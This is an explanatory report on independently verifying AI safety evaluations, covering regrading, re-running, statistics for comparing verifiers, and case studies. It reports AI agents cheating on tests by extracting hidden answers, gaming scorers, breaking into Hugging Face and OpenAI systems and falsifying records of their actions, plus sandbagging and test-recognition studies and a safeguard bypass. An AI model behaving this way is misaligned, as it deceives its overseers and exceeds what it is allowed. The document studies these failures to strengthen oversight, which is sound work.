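In the invented coding agent example, the developer reports 4 harmful runs in 400. The verifier's easiest option is to regrade the developer's saved transcripts without running the model again. This can reveal harmful runs that the original graders missed, rules they applied inconsistently, and arithmetic errors. Regrading can change a result greatly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR's first scoring of GPT-5.4 implied a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

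Transcripts cannot show which model produced them or which runs the developer left out. For example, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) scored saved programs from a second run of several models. It could not confirm that both runs had used identical model files, so it does not treat the scores as evidence about the original checkpoints.

A verifier with access to the model can rerun the developer's test code and produce new transcripts. This may reveal that the developer got a lucky result, left out unfavourable runs, or used different settings from those it reported. However, rerunning a test repeats any faults in it. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones. Anyone who runs the same code will get about the same misleading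 score.

A verifier can also rebuild the test from its published description, writing its own prompts, harness and grader. If the results agree, the developer's figure probably does not depend on an unreported detail of its code. If they disagree, either party could have made an error, or the description could be too vague. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The prompt wording differed in all four, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied these settings for one OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions, chance could explain that spread.

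The most thorough kind of re-run tests the same claim by a different method. SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming problems, counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests, and people often read the score as a measure of how useful a model is to programmers. METR (2026) asked maintainers of the software projects to review solutions that had passed. They would have rejected about half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Running the tests again would not have revealed this. The solutions did pass the tests, so the result does not make the original scores false. METR also notes that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

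For the coding agent, a verifier using a different method might search records of real internal use for harmful actions. This could show that the 400 test tasks were less likely to prompt harmful actions than real use, but it would provide little evidence about whether the developer counted the agent's 4 failures correctly. Each depth of re-run catches different faults, so a verifier should choose one based on what it has reason to doubt.

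### What to hold fixed and what to report

NAAIMES distinguishes how testers score outputs from how they get the model to produce them. Scoring should always be comparable. How much testers should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose, since a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. However much they standardise, their report has to contain enough detail for someone else to find out why results differ.

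| Item | What to record | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An identifier for the exact weights, and who ran them | Another version may behave differently |
| Safeguards | Which filters and monitors were on | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Prompts | The full text, including standing instructions | Wording can encourage or discourage an action |
| Tools | Everything the model could use, including the internet | A browser may lead it to the answers |
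| Budget | Time, reasoning effort and tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) | A model may run out before it finishes a hard task |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and how they combine into a score | A 10% chance per try becomes 65% over ten tries |
| Elicitation | All efforts to draw out the model's ability | Weak effort understates a dangerous skill |
| Grader | The scoring rules, and the version of any model that grades | A lenient grader misses failures |
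| Task version | The release used, and any tasks left out | Repairs and omissions change the average |

Changes in test setup can have large effects on a model's score. Epoch found that changing the agent software around a model moved its SWE-bench Verified score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. When the AI Security Institute raised the token budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. Epoch traced some low scores to hosts that cut answers short, and found one route on which the reasoning setting never reached the model, so all three levels performed alike.

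NAAIMES warns that testers who refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score will overstate what the model can do on new ones. As a starting point, it suggests holding back 20% to 30% of the questions until the refining is over. It also recommends storing complete transcripts of the model's and the grader's work, along with the exact version of the test code.

Much published data omits settings that a verifier needs to re-run the measurement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations and found that 202 lacked the temperature, the token limit or both. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the reported scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A score reported without its settings may still be correct, but a verifier that got 92% could not tell which of the published scores its result contradicted.

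### Comparing two results

Suppose the verifier executes 400 new runs of the coding agent and finds 12 harmful ones. The developer's rate was 1% and the verifier's is 3%, a gap of 2 percentage points. Each rate carries sampling error, and the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce, combines the two:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 400 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.0099, or 0.99 percentage points.

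The gap is therefore about twice its standard error. If both parties had measured the same underlying rate, they would see a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. That figure is an approximation that is unreliable when failures are few, and Fisher's exact test gives about 7%. The result is a good reason to investigate, but it is too weak to support an accusation.

It also does not establish that the true rate is 3%. The approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from just above zero to nearly 4 percentage points, and the comparison cannot show which party made the better measurement. Neither result alone meets the strict upper-bound rule for a 2% threshold, so training would stay paused whichever figure the parties preferred.

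To find out why their results differ, the parties can swap one component at a time. If the verifier's graders read the developer's 400 transcripts and count 11 harmful runs instead of 4, differences in grading explain most of the gap. If they also count 4, the verifier can run its tasks in the developer's harness, then check that both parties had the same checkpoint.

If both parties ran the model once on each of the same 400 tasks, they can learn more by comparing results task by task than by comparing totals. Suppose the developer recorded 4 failures and the verifier recorded 12. If the verifier's 12 include the developer's 4, eight tasks changed outcome, all for the worse. If the two set-ups were equivalent, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and all eight would go in the same direction less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of failures don't overlap, 12 tasks changed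 for the worse and 4 for the better, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly 8% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so a developer that shares only totals withholds useful evidence.

The comparison is weaker if the runs are not independent. If the 400 runs are 40 tasks attempted ten times each, and each party drew its own 40, one unusually tempting task could account for most of the verifier's 12 failures. With the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the variance grows by a factor of 2.8 and the standard error rises to about 1.65 points. The gap is then 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. Statisticians can also estimate the difficulty of each task directly. NIST, the American standards institute, tried this with 22 models on three benchmarks and found that the method measured uncertainty more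 efficiently than simpler ones.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-execute 2% of submitted results and flag any that fall outside the developer's reported confidence interval. But the verifier's figure also has sampling error, so on fresh tasks an honest re-run of equal size would fall outside a 95% interval about one time in six. If the re-run uses identical tasks, much of the variation cancels out, and an interval meant to cover new tasks may be so wide that it hides a real difference.

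### A case of near agreement

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with results from its own runs. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5% with a standard error of 2.2 points. xAI had reported 87.5% for Grok 4, and Epoch measured 87%. None of the eight gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

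This is encouraging, though the test could miss modest inflation. For GPT-5, a gap had to exceed about 4.3 points to count as statistically significant. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about one time in eight.

GPQA is also easy to re-run, because it has fixed questions with one right answer each and needs few tools. Developers want high scores on it, but a low score is more convenient for them on a test of bioweapons knowledge. They can get one without altering any data, by making little effort to draw out the model's ability. Agreement on GPQA scores is therefore weak evidence about whether developers test thoroughly for dangerous skills.

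### When the set-up decides the answer

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must learn to play without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it with a "Standard" harness that treats every company's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

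ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that used OpenAI's own memory features, at about $19,000. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to "none", so extra reasoning did not make up for the missing memory features in the Standard harness.

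Both figures are sound, and ARC Prize now publishes both. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the adapter shows what Astra can do with the features its maker supplies. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this comparison itself. For a safety claim that a model *lacks* some ability, the higher score matters more, because a malicious user can switch on the same features.

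METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced widely different answers from a single set of runs. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported how its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on the treatment of these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
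| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

That interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Re-running the tests would not settle the disagreement, which is about what should count as success. Counting every cheat as a failure could understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it did not do.

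METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own measurements. METR was right to publish all three estimates, because the 11.3-hour figure alone would have looked much more reliable than it was.

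### OpenAI's playbook

OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026, between METR's reports on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The company asks evaluators to say which of three kinds of claim they are testing, because each kind needs a different harness.

To find out what a model can do at its best, an evaluator should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. If performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound. To compare models, the evaluator should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness for all models or a set of harnesses chosen beforehand. A test of safeguards should simulate the attacker the developer has in mind. In tests of GPT-5.5, experts at the AI Security Institute found a way of phrasing requests that got past the model's cyber safeguards, then built a harness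 that reapplied it automatically throughout long tasks. An evaluator who had tried only single prompts might have judged the safeguards much stronger.

OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $20, the success rate is only 2%, but a criminal could expect to succeed for about $1,000.

Evaluators should then check for five things that distort scores: exploited loopholes, refusals, test answers the model has already seen, broken tasks, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging by telling GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo found signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of those samples and none of the comparison samples, so its correct answers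 are weaker evidence that it does not sandbag.

This advice is useful, and much of it makes it harder for a developer to present a weak test as proof of safety. OpenAI has backed it by giving METR and Apollo access to models' reasoning, which outsiders need to detect sandbagging. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding-agent software. That is reasonable for finding a model's full ability, and Codex's command-line version is open source, but it means the developer supplies part of the measuring instrument. Evaluators should record which version of Codex they used and also try another harness.

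The playbook has two larger gaps. It leaves open how to evaluate misalignment, the subject of all four claims that Apollo is now assessing at OpenAI. And its closing list of details to report would do more to help people understand an evaluation than to help them repeat it. OpenAI asks for "the model" but not the exact checkpoint. It also asks for enough detail about the tasks to show what they test, but another evaluator may need much more to rebuild them.

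### The NeurIPS proposal

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to stop accepting papers that call a model safe enough without evidence that someone independent can examine.

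Each paper would carry an inventory of its safety claims. For every claim, the researchers would state which checkpoint they tested, in what environment, with which components, and what uncertainty remains. They would also assign it to one of three tiers:

- **Public:** the researchers release prompts, code, scoring rules and version identifiers, enough for anyone to re-run the test.
- **Controlled:** release would be dangerous, so a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a statement on whether it supports the claim.
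- **Restricted:** not even a panel can see the material. The claim may appear as context, but the paper cannot use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims, based on 2,400 secret prompts, that a model's help with weapons stays below a threshold. The panel receives the prompts, the scoring of each answer, the rationale for the threshold and access to the checkpoint. It finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but publishes three caveats without revealing the prompts. The grading model's scores differed from those of most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, nobody had tested the model as an agent with tools, and nobody had checked whether it recognised that it was being tested.

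The inventory and scope statement could start immediately and with few resources, but the panel would need more. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a pilot of at most five papers a year, with five to seven panel members spending a combined 40 to 60 hours on each paper. That is enough time to read carefully and perhaps regrade a sample, but probably not to rebuild a demanding test. A "Confidentially Reviewed" label could therefore suggest a more thorough check than the panel had done, unless the accompanying statement also described how thorough the check was.

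Relying on a conference also limits what the proposal can achieve. Developers make most of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which they never submit to NeurIPS. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit important work there because they value the standing peer review gives them. That gives the conference some influence over what a company publishes as science, but none over whether it releases a model. The claim inventory is the most valuable part of the scheme, and developers could attach one to every system card.

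### Test materials that must stay secret

One objection to re-running measurements is that some tests are themselves dangerous. To learn whether a model can help build a biological weapon, testers may need detailed questions with correct answers, and anyone who obtained them would have part of the instructions for building one. A working method for defeating safeguards is just as sensitive. Less dangerous tests also need some secrecy, because developers may train later models on published questions, deliberately or not, after which the scores mean little.

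This objection rules out publishing the test but not re-running it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends different disclosures for different audiences. The public would learn how the testers built and validated a dangerous question set, and might see harmless sample questions. Vetted recipients, such as government institutes, could receive the actual questions, and the developer would get the full details of any vulnerability in order to fix it. ISED also suggests that independent bodies keep a large share of each test set private to guard against contamination.

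Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep the material inside the secure systems of an existing institution, forbid local copies and log every access. They would also match the reviewer to the danger, so that a body equipped for chemical and biological work would review claims about those weapons. These precautions reduce the risk of a leak but cannot remove it, and the risk grows with each person given access. They also leave few people able to check the result.

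How much material the developer must share depends on the depth of the re-run. A verifier who regrades transcripts or runs the developer's code must see the dangerous questions and answers. A specialist group such as SecureBio can instead test the same claim with its own questions, so the developer doesn't have to share any. This requires access to the model with its safeguards off, and the result will be harder to compare with the developer's. For the most dangerous material, this is better than accepting the developer's figure without a check.

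## Combining the results of several verifiers

A second verifier's agreement adds much to a result only if the two verifiers could have gone wrong in different ways. A *shared error* is a mistake that several verifiers make because they use the same data, tools, assumptions or access. For instance, if a developer gives three verifiers the same incomplete log, all three may honestly report that they found no sabotage in it, and readers will learn little more than they would from one report.

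### What another verifier adds

Suppose several verifiers measure the coding agent's rate of harmful runs and average their results. Unrelated errors partly cancel in the average, but errors in the same direction do not. If n verifiers are equally accurate, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent verifiers. The denominator is the same correction that earlier reduced 400 repeated runs to about 143. Four verifiers with r = 0.5 therefore count as 4 / 2.5 = 1.6.

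| Verifiers | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Any number | No limit | Below 5 | Below 2 | Below 1.25 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. Four verifiers with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.5 independent verifiers, more than any number could reach at a correlation of 0.5. A programme that already has three or four similar verifiers would usually do better to find one who works differently than to hire another of the same kind.

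Shared errors do even more damage when verifiers give pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose each verifier wrongly passes a false claim one time in five. If their errors are independent, three verifiers will all pass it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Now suppose half of each verifier's errors have a common cause, such as the incomplete log, which makes all three err in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each verifier errs independently with a probability of 1/9, which keeps its overall error rate at one in five. All three then pass the false claim with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10%, and adding more verifiers that share the same cause of error cannot bring this below 10%.

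A regulator can estimate how much verifiers' errors overlap by planting faults and recording which ones each verifier misses. If two verifiers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults, they should both miss about 4 of them if their errors are independent. If they both miss 11, they probably share about half of their errors. Showing that joint misses are rare takes many planted faults. To show with 95% confidence that three verifiers jointly miss fewer than 0.8% of faults, the regulator would have to plant 373 and find that at least one verifier caught each of them.

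Two verifiers who search the same records separately can also estimate how many violations they have both missed. If one finds 20 violations, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the second verifier has found 60% of the first one's violations. If it found the same share of all violations, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are still missing. Ecologists use much the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if neither verifier can detect some kinds of violation, because it will leave those violations out.

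Verifiers can share errors for reasons that have little to do with method, such as depending on the same developer for money. Models may also recognise tests and mask unsafe behaviour, a possibility Navaie (2026) takes seriously in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. This could mislead every verifier at once.

### Independent programs that failed together

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independent errors in N-version programming, where several people write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting system accepts the majority's answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether they do.

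Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults each time. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

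Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs as many as eight failed together. If failures were independent, the chance of that happening at least once in a million tests would be less than one in a billion, even if the four worst programs failed once in every 100 tests and the others once in every 1,000. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

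Knight and Leveson had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work alone. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most difficulty, the answers were surprisingly similar. AI verifiers are likely to make the same mistakes as each other too. Two groups with separate staff and code may overlook the same kind of sabotage because it is hard to detect.

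The experiment used students and a single problem, so its failure rates are weak evidence about other software. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing the work. But the finding requires only evidence that separate development fails to guarantee independence, not a particular rate of joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable, and they also reject it as an axiom.

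Knight and Leveson also criticised earlier experiments in which an output counted as correct whenever two versions agreed. Those experiments could not detect an error that both versions shared. People who take agreement between two AI verifiers as proof that both are right make the same mistake.

Independence can also fail because of the specification. In one earlier experiment, the same person wrote all three specifications, although each was in a different specification language. Verifiers have a similar problem if they all use the developer's definition of a harmful action. They may count such actions correctly and agree with each other even though the definition leaves out the behaviour that matters.

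Language models have made it cheap to write extra programs, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of a program. Extra AI graders are also cheap, but a verifier that grades transcripts with ten copies of one model should expect them to miss many of the same things. Graders from different developers would probably share fewer errors, though they may still have learned from similar data.

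### Rules for a joint verdict

The writers of an exit criterion have to decide in advance how to combine the verifiers' results, because each rule makes a different kind of error more likely. The table assumes three verifiers, each of which passes 20% of false claims and fails 10% of true ones. "Half shared" means that half of each verifier's errors have a common cause, as in the example above.

| Rule | Passes a false claim (independent) | Passes a false claim (half shared) | Fails a true claim (independent) | Fails a true claim (half shared) |
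|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must pass it | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| One pass is enough | 48.8% | 36.8% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Requiring every verifier to pass the claim protects the public best, but it also holds back many models that meet the standard. A majority rule causes fewer false alarms but lets two careless verifiers outvote a careful one. A developer who consults three verifiers and publishes only the favourable report is in effect treating one pass as enough, a rule few people would openly propose.

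Requiring a unanimous vote is a poor substitute for using verifiers who work differently, because unanimity reduces false passes much less when verifiers share errors. When their errors are independent, unanimity cuts the false-pass rate to a thirteenth of the rate under majority rule. When half of their errors are shared, it cuts the rate only from 13.1% to 10.1%, and it still fails more than three times as many true claims as majority rule does.

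Two more rules apply to numerical results. The *worst-result* rule uses the measurement least favourable to the developer, and the *pooled-estimate* rule combines all the data. Suppose the limit is 2%, and three verifiers each test the coding agent on 400 fresh runs and find 3, 4 and 5 harmful ones. The 95% upper bounds are 1.93%, 2.27% and about 2.6%. Only one verifier's result is within the limit, so the developer fails under the unanimity, majority and worst-result rules. But the pooled data show 12 harmful runs in 1,200, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6%, so the developer passes under the pooled-estimate rule.

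Pooling is the better rule here because all three verifiers measured the same thing and their results differed by no more than chance would explain. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass the pooled test about 85% of the time, but would pass all three separate 400-run tests only about 8% of the time. The unanimity and worst-result rules also become stricter with every verifier added, so a developer would have a reason to use fewer verifiers.

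Now suppose the counts are 0, 0 and 12. The pooled result is the same, but if all three verifiers had measured the same rate, all 12 harmful runs would come from a single verifier about once in 177,000 times. That verifier has probably found harder tasks or a better way to provoke the agent. Pooling would hide this difference, while the worst-result rule would base the decision on that verifier's result.

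The rule for combining results should depend on the claim. Pooling suits a rate that all the verifiers measure by the same procedure. The highest score suits a claim about the most a model can do, since a verifier who gets a low score may not have tried hard enough. If a developer claims that no attack defeats a safeguard, one successful attack refutes the claim once somebody else has confirmed it, even if most verifiers found none.

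Some engineers have avoided voting. Knight and Leveson describe a pair of programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Training could similarly pause when verifiers seriously disagree, and stay paused until they have explained the disagreement. This protects against errors that differ between verifiers, but a mistake they all make would not trigger a pause.

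### Variation within and between laboratories

Before verifiers can explain a disagreement, they need to know whether it is larger than ordinary variation. Chemists test a method's reliability by sending portions of the same material to several laboratories, which each measure it more than once. The scatter among one laboratory's results shows the repeatability of its measurements. If the laboratories' averages differ by more than that scatter would explain, differences between the laboratories, such as their staff, equipment or procedures, are affecting the results.

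AI verifiers could do the same for a safeguard. Imagine that four verifiers each plant 1,000 violations to test a monitor, repeat the test three times, and record the percentage it catches:

| Verifier | Three results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94, 95, 96 | 95 |
| B | 93, 94, 95 | 94 |
| C | 95, 96, 97 | 96 |
| D | 87, 88, 89 | 88 |

The variance within each verifier's results is 1, so the repeatability standard deviation is 1 percentage point. The variance of the four averages is 12.92. Because each average comes from three results, variation within verifiers contributes about 0.33 of this, and the remaining 12.58 is variation between verifiers. Adding the within-verifier variance of 1 to the between-verifier variance of 12.58 gives 13.58, and its square root is the reproducibility standard deviation, about 3.7 points. A developer who had seen only verifier A's results would have thought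 the figure reliable to within about a point, but a single test by another verifier could easily differ by four.

To check whether D is an outlier, statisticians divide its distance from a reference value by the uncertainty in both:

normalised difference = (x − X) / √(U² + V²)

Here x is the verifier's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their 95% uncertainties. A normalised difference above 1 or below −1 calls for investigation. The other three verifiers average 95, which is 7 points above D's result. If D's uncertainty is 2 points and the reference's is 1.5, D's normalised difference is −7 / 2.5 = −2.8.

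This flags the gap but does not show who is wrong. D may have a faulty grader, or it may have planted subtler violations than the others and found a weakness they missed. A verifier can also avoid being flagged by claiming a large uncertainty. If D had claimed an uncertainty of 10 points, its normalised difference would be only about −0.7 and nobody would investigate. Organisers should therefore limit the uncertainty a verifier may claim.

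The verifiers should first confirm that they tested the same checkpoint with the same safeguards, then exchange materials and swap one component at a time, as when comparing two results. If D's violations are subtler, the others should repeat their tests with those violations. If D's grader was faulty, D should publish the old and corrected figures and the reason for the change. If nobody finds the cause by the deadline, the verifiers have to apply the verdict rule. All four should record their results before seeing anyone else's, because a verifier that learns its result differs from the rest may look harder for errors in its own work than the others do in theirs.

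International arms control already relies on this kind of replication. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, samples analysed off-site go to at least two designated laboratories. To earn and keep that designation, a laboratory must regularly pass proficiency tests in which it identifies chemicals in samples whose contents the organisers know. Frontier AI has no equivalent set of reference samples. The closest substitute would be copies of a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw, which verifiers would examine without knowing what the flaw was. If a verifier repeatedly missed such flaws, there would be little reason to rely on it to find them in real models.

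The government institutes in the NAAIMES network have begun with simpler exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available Meta model, on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. A later exercise led by Singapore tested two models in ten languages, with institutes contributing the languages they knew. That widened coverage greatly but made results harder to compare. If a model does worse in one language, the cause may be the model or the people who translated and graded the test. Two teams working separately in the same language could help identify the cause.

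### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, an early case of two developers acting as each other's verifiers. Each company relaxed some safety filters that would have blocked the other's in-house alignment tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise.

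Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and two of its own. In the largest test, an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4 started from 250 prompts and simulated long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Another instance of Opus 4 scored about 1,250 conversations for each model, without being told which model it was grading. OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, and every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with users).

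The result for o3 is the most credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. The comparisons that favoured Anthropic's own models are weaker evidence, since Claude Opus 4 both ran the conversations and graded them, and any blind spot it had could affect both steps. Anthropic also knew its own models better, had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and had to leave out o3-pro because its tools did not support that model. For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues prioritised broad impressions of which behaviours were present over precise comparisons.

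The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which does less harm to independence than sharing them during testing would have. Because they had used different tests, the exercise could reveal problems a developer had overlooked in its own models, but it could not show whether either company could reproduce the other's measurements. All the models were also already public, so the findings came too late to inform the original release decisions.

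### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and a team from METR and Redwood Research published separate reports on the July break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what the METR and Redwood team learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. The two reports overlap only partly.

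| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour, the security breach, its causes in training, and planned fixes | Seven agreed questions about the models involved and their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and cooperation, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Evidence | The company's own systems, training records and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and conversations with nine researchers |

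The reports agree on the main points. Both attribute most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, and find that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI adds that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they were trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, this seemed to be the main motive for roughly 60%, while roughly 30% seemed to be after solutions or other agents' records. However, an AI did the classification, and the investigators had no time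 to check it closely. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to their view. It reports that many agents continued after they had the correct answer because they expected the scorer to reject it. The difference matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would not deter an agent that wants to deceive the scorer.

A more serious conflict concerns the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified records of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was small. OpenAI stated that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors receive different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI meant a narrower kind of tampering. The investigators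 did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. An outside party with access to both sets of records should settle the question, because much of the evidence in both reports comes from logs.

The investigation included one valuable replication. OpenAI first provided about 285 selected transcripts, and the investigators' analysis suggested that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the figure at roughly 30%, and supplied a much larger set. Wijk and colleagues estimated that the final data covered a little over 90%. If they had accepted the first selection, two reports could have agreed while missing most of what happened.

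Even so, both reports depend on data that OpenAI collected. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they had to rely for much of the analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had lied. A model from another developer could have reanalysed a random sample of the transcripts. Matching conclusions would have been some evidence that the findings did not result from errors peculiar to Sol.

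No second party investigated large parts of the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had said a full inquiry should trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the planned fixes would work. The agreed questions left out both subjects, as well as the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the public still knows very little about that attack. OpenAI's account may be accurate, but on these subjects readers have only the developer's description of its own failure.

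### Covering more ground or checking the same ground twice

In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that another outside firm, the security company CrowdStrike, was helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done inside OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, while METR and Redwood assessed the models' behaviour. Many current programmes divide the work this way, as do OpenAI's agreements with its four embedded assessors. Giving each verifier a different question covers more ground but doesn't replicate any result, so if four verifiers each approve a different claim, each claim has had only one outside check.

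Replication seems to be scarce in AI safety research too. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such checks could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also classified the papers alone, so the finding is preliminary.

Dividing the work among the verifiers is often the right place to start. Suppose a model has one serious fault, equally likely to be in any of four areas, and a verifier who examines the right area finds it 80% of the time. Four verifiers who take one area each will find the fault 80% of the time. If all four examine the same area, they will almost certainly find a fault there but will miss one in any of the other three, so their chance of finding it is about 25%.

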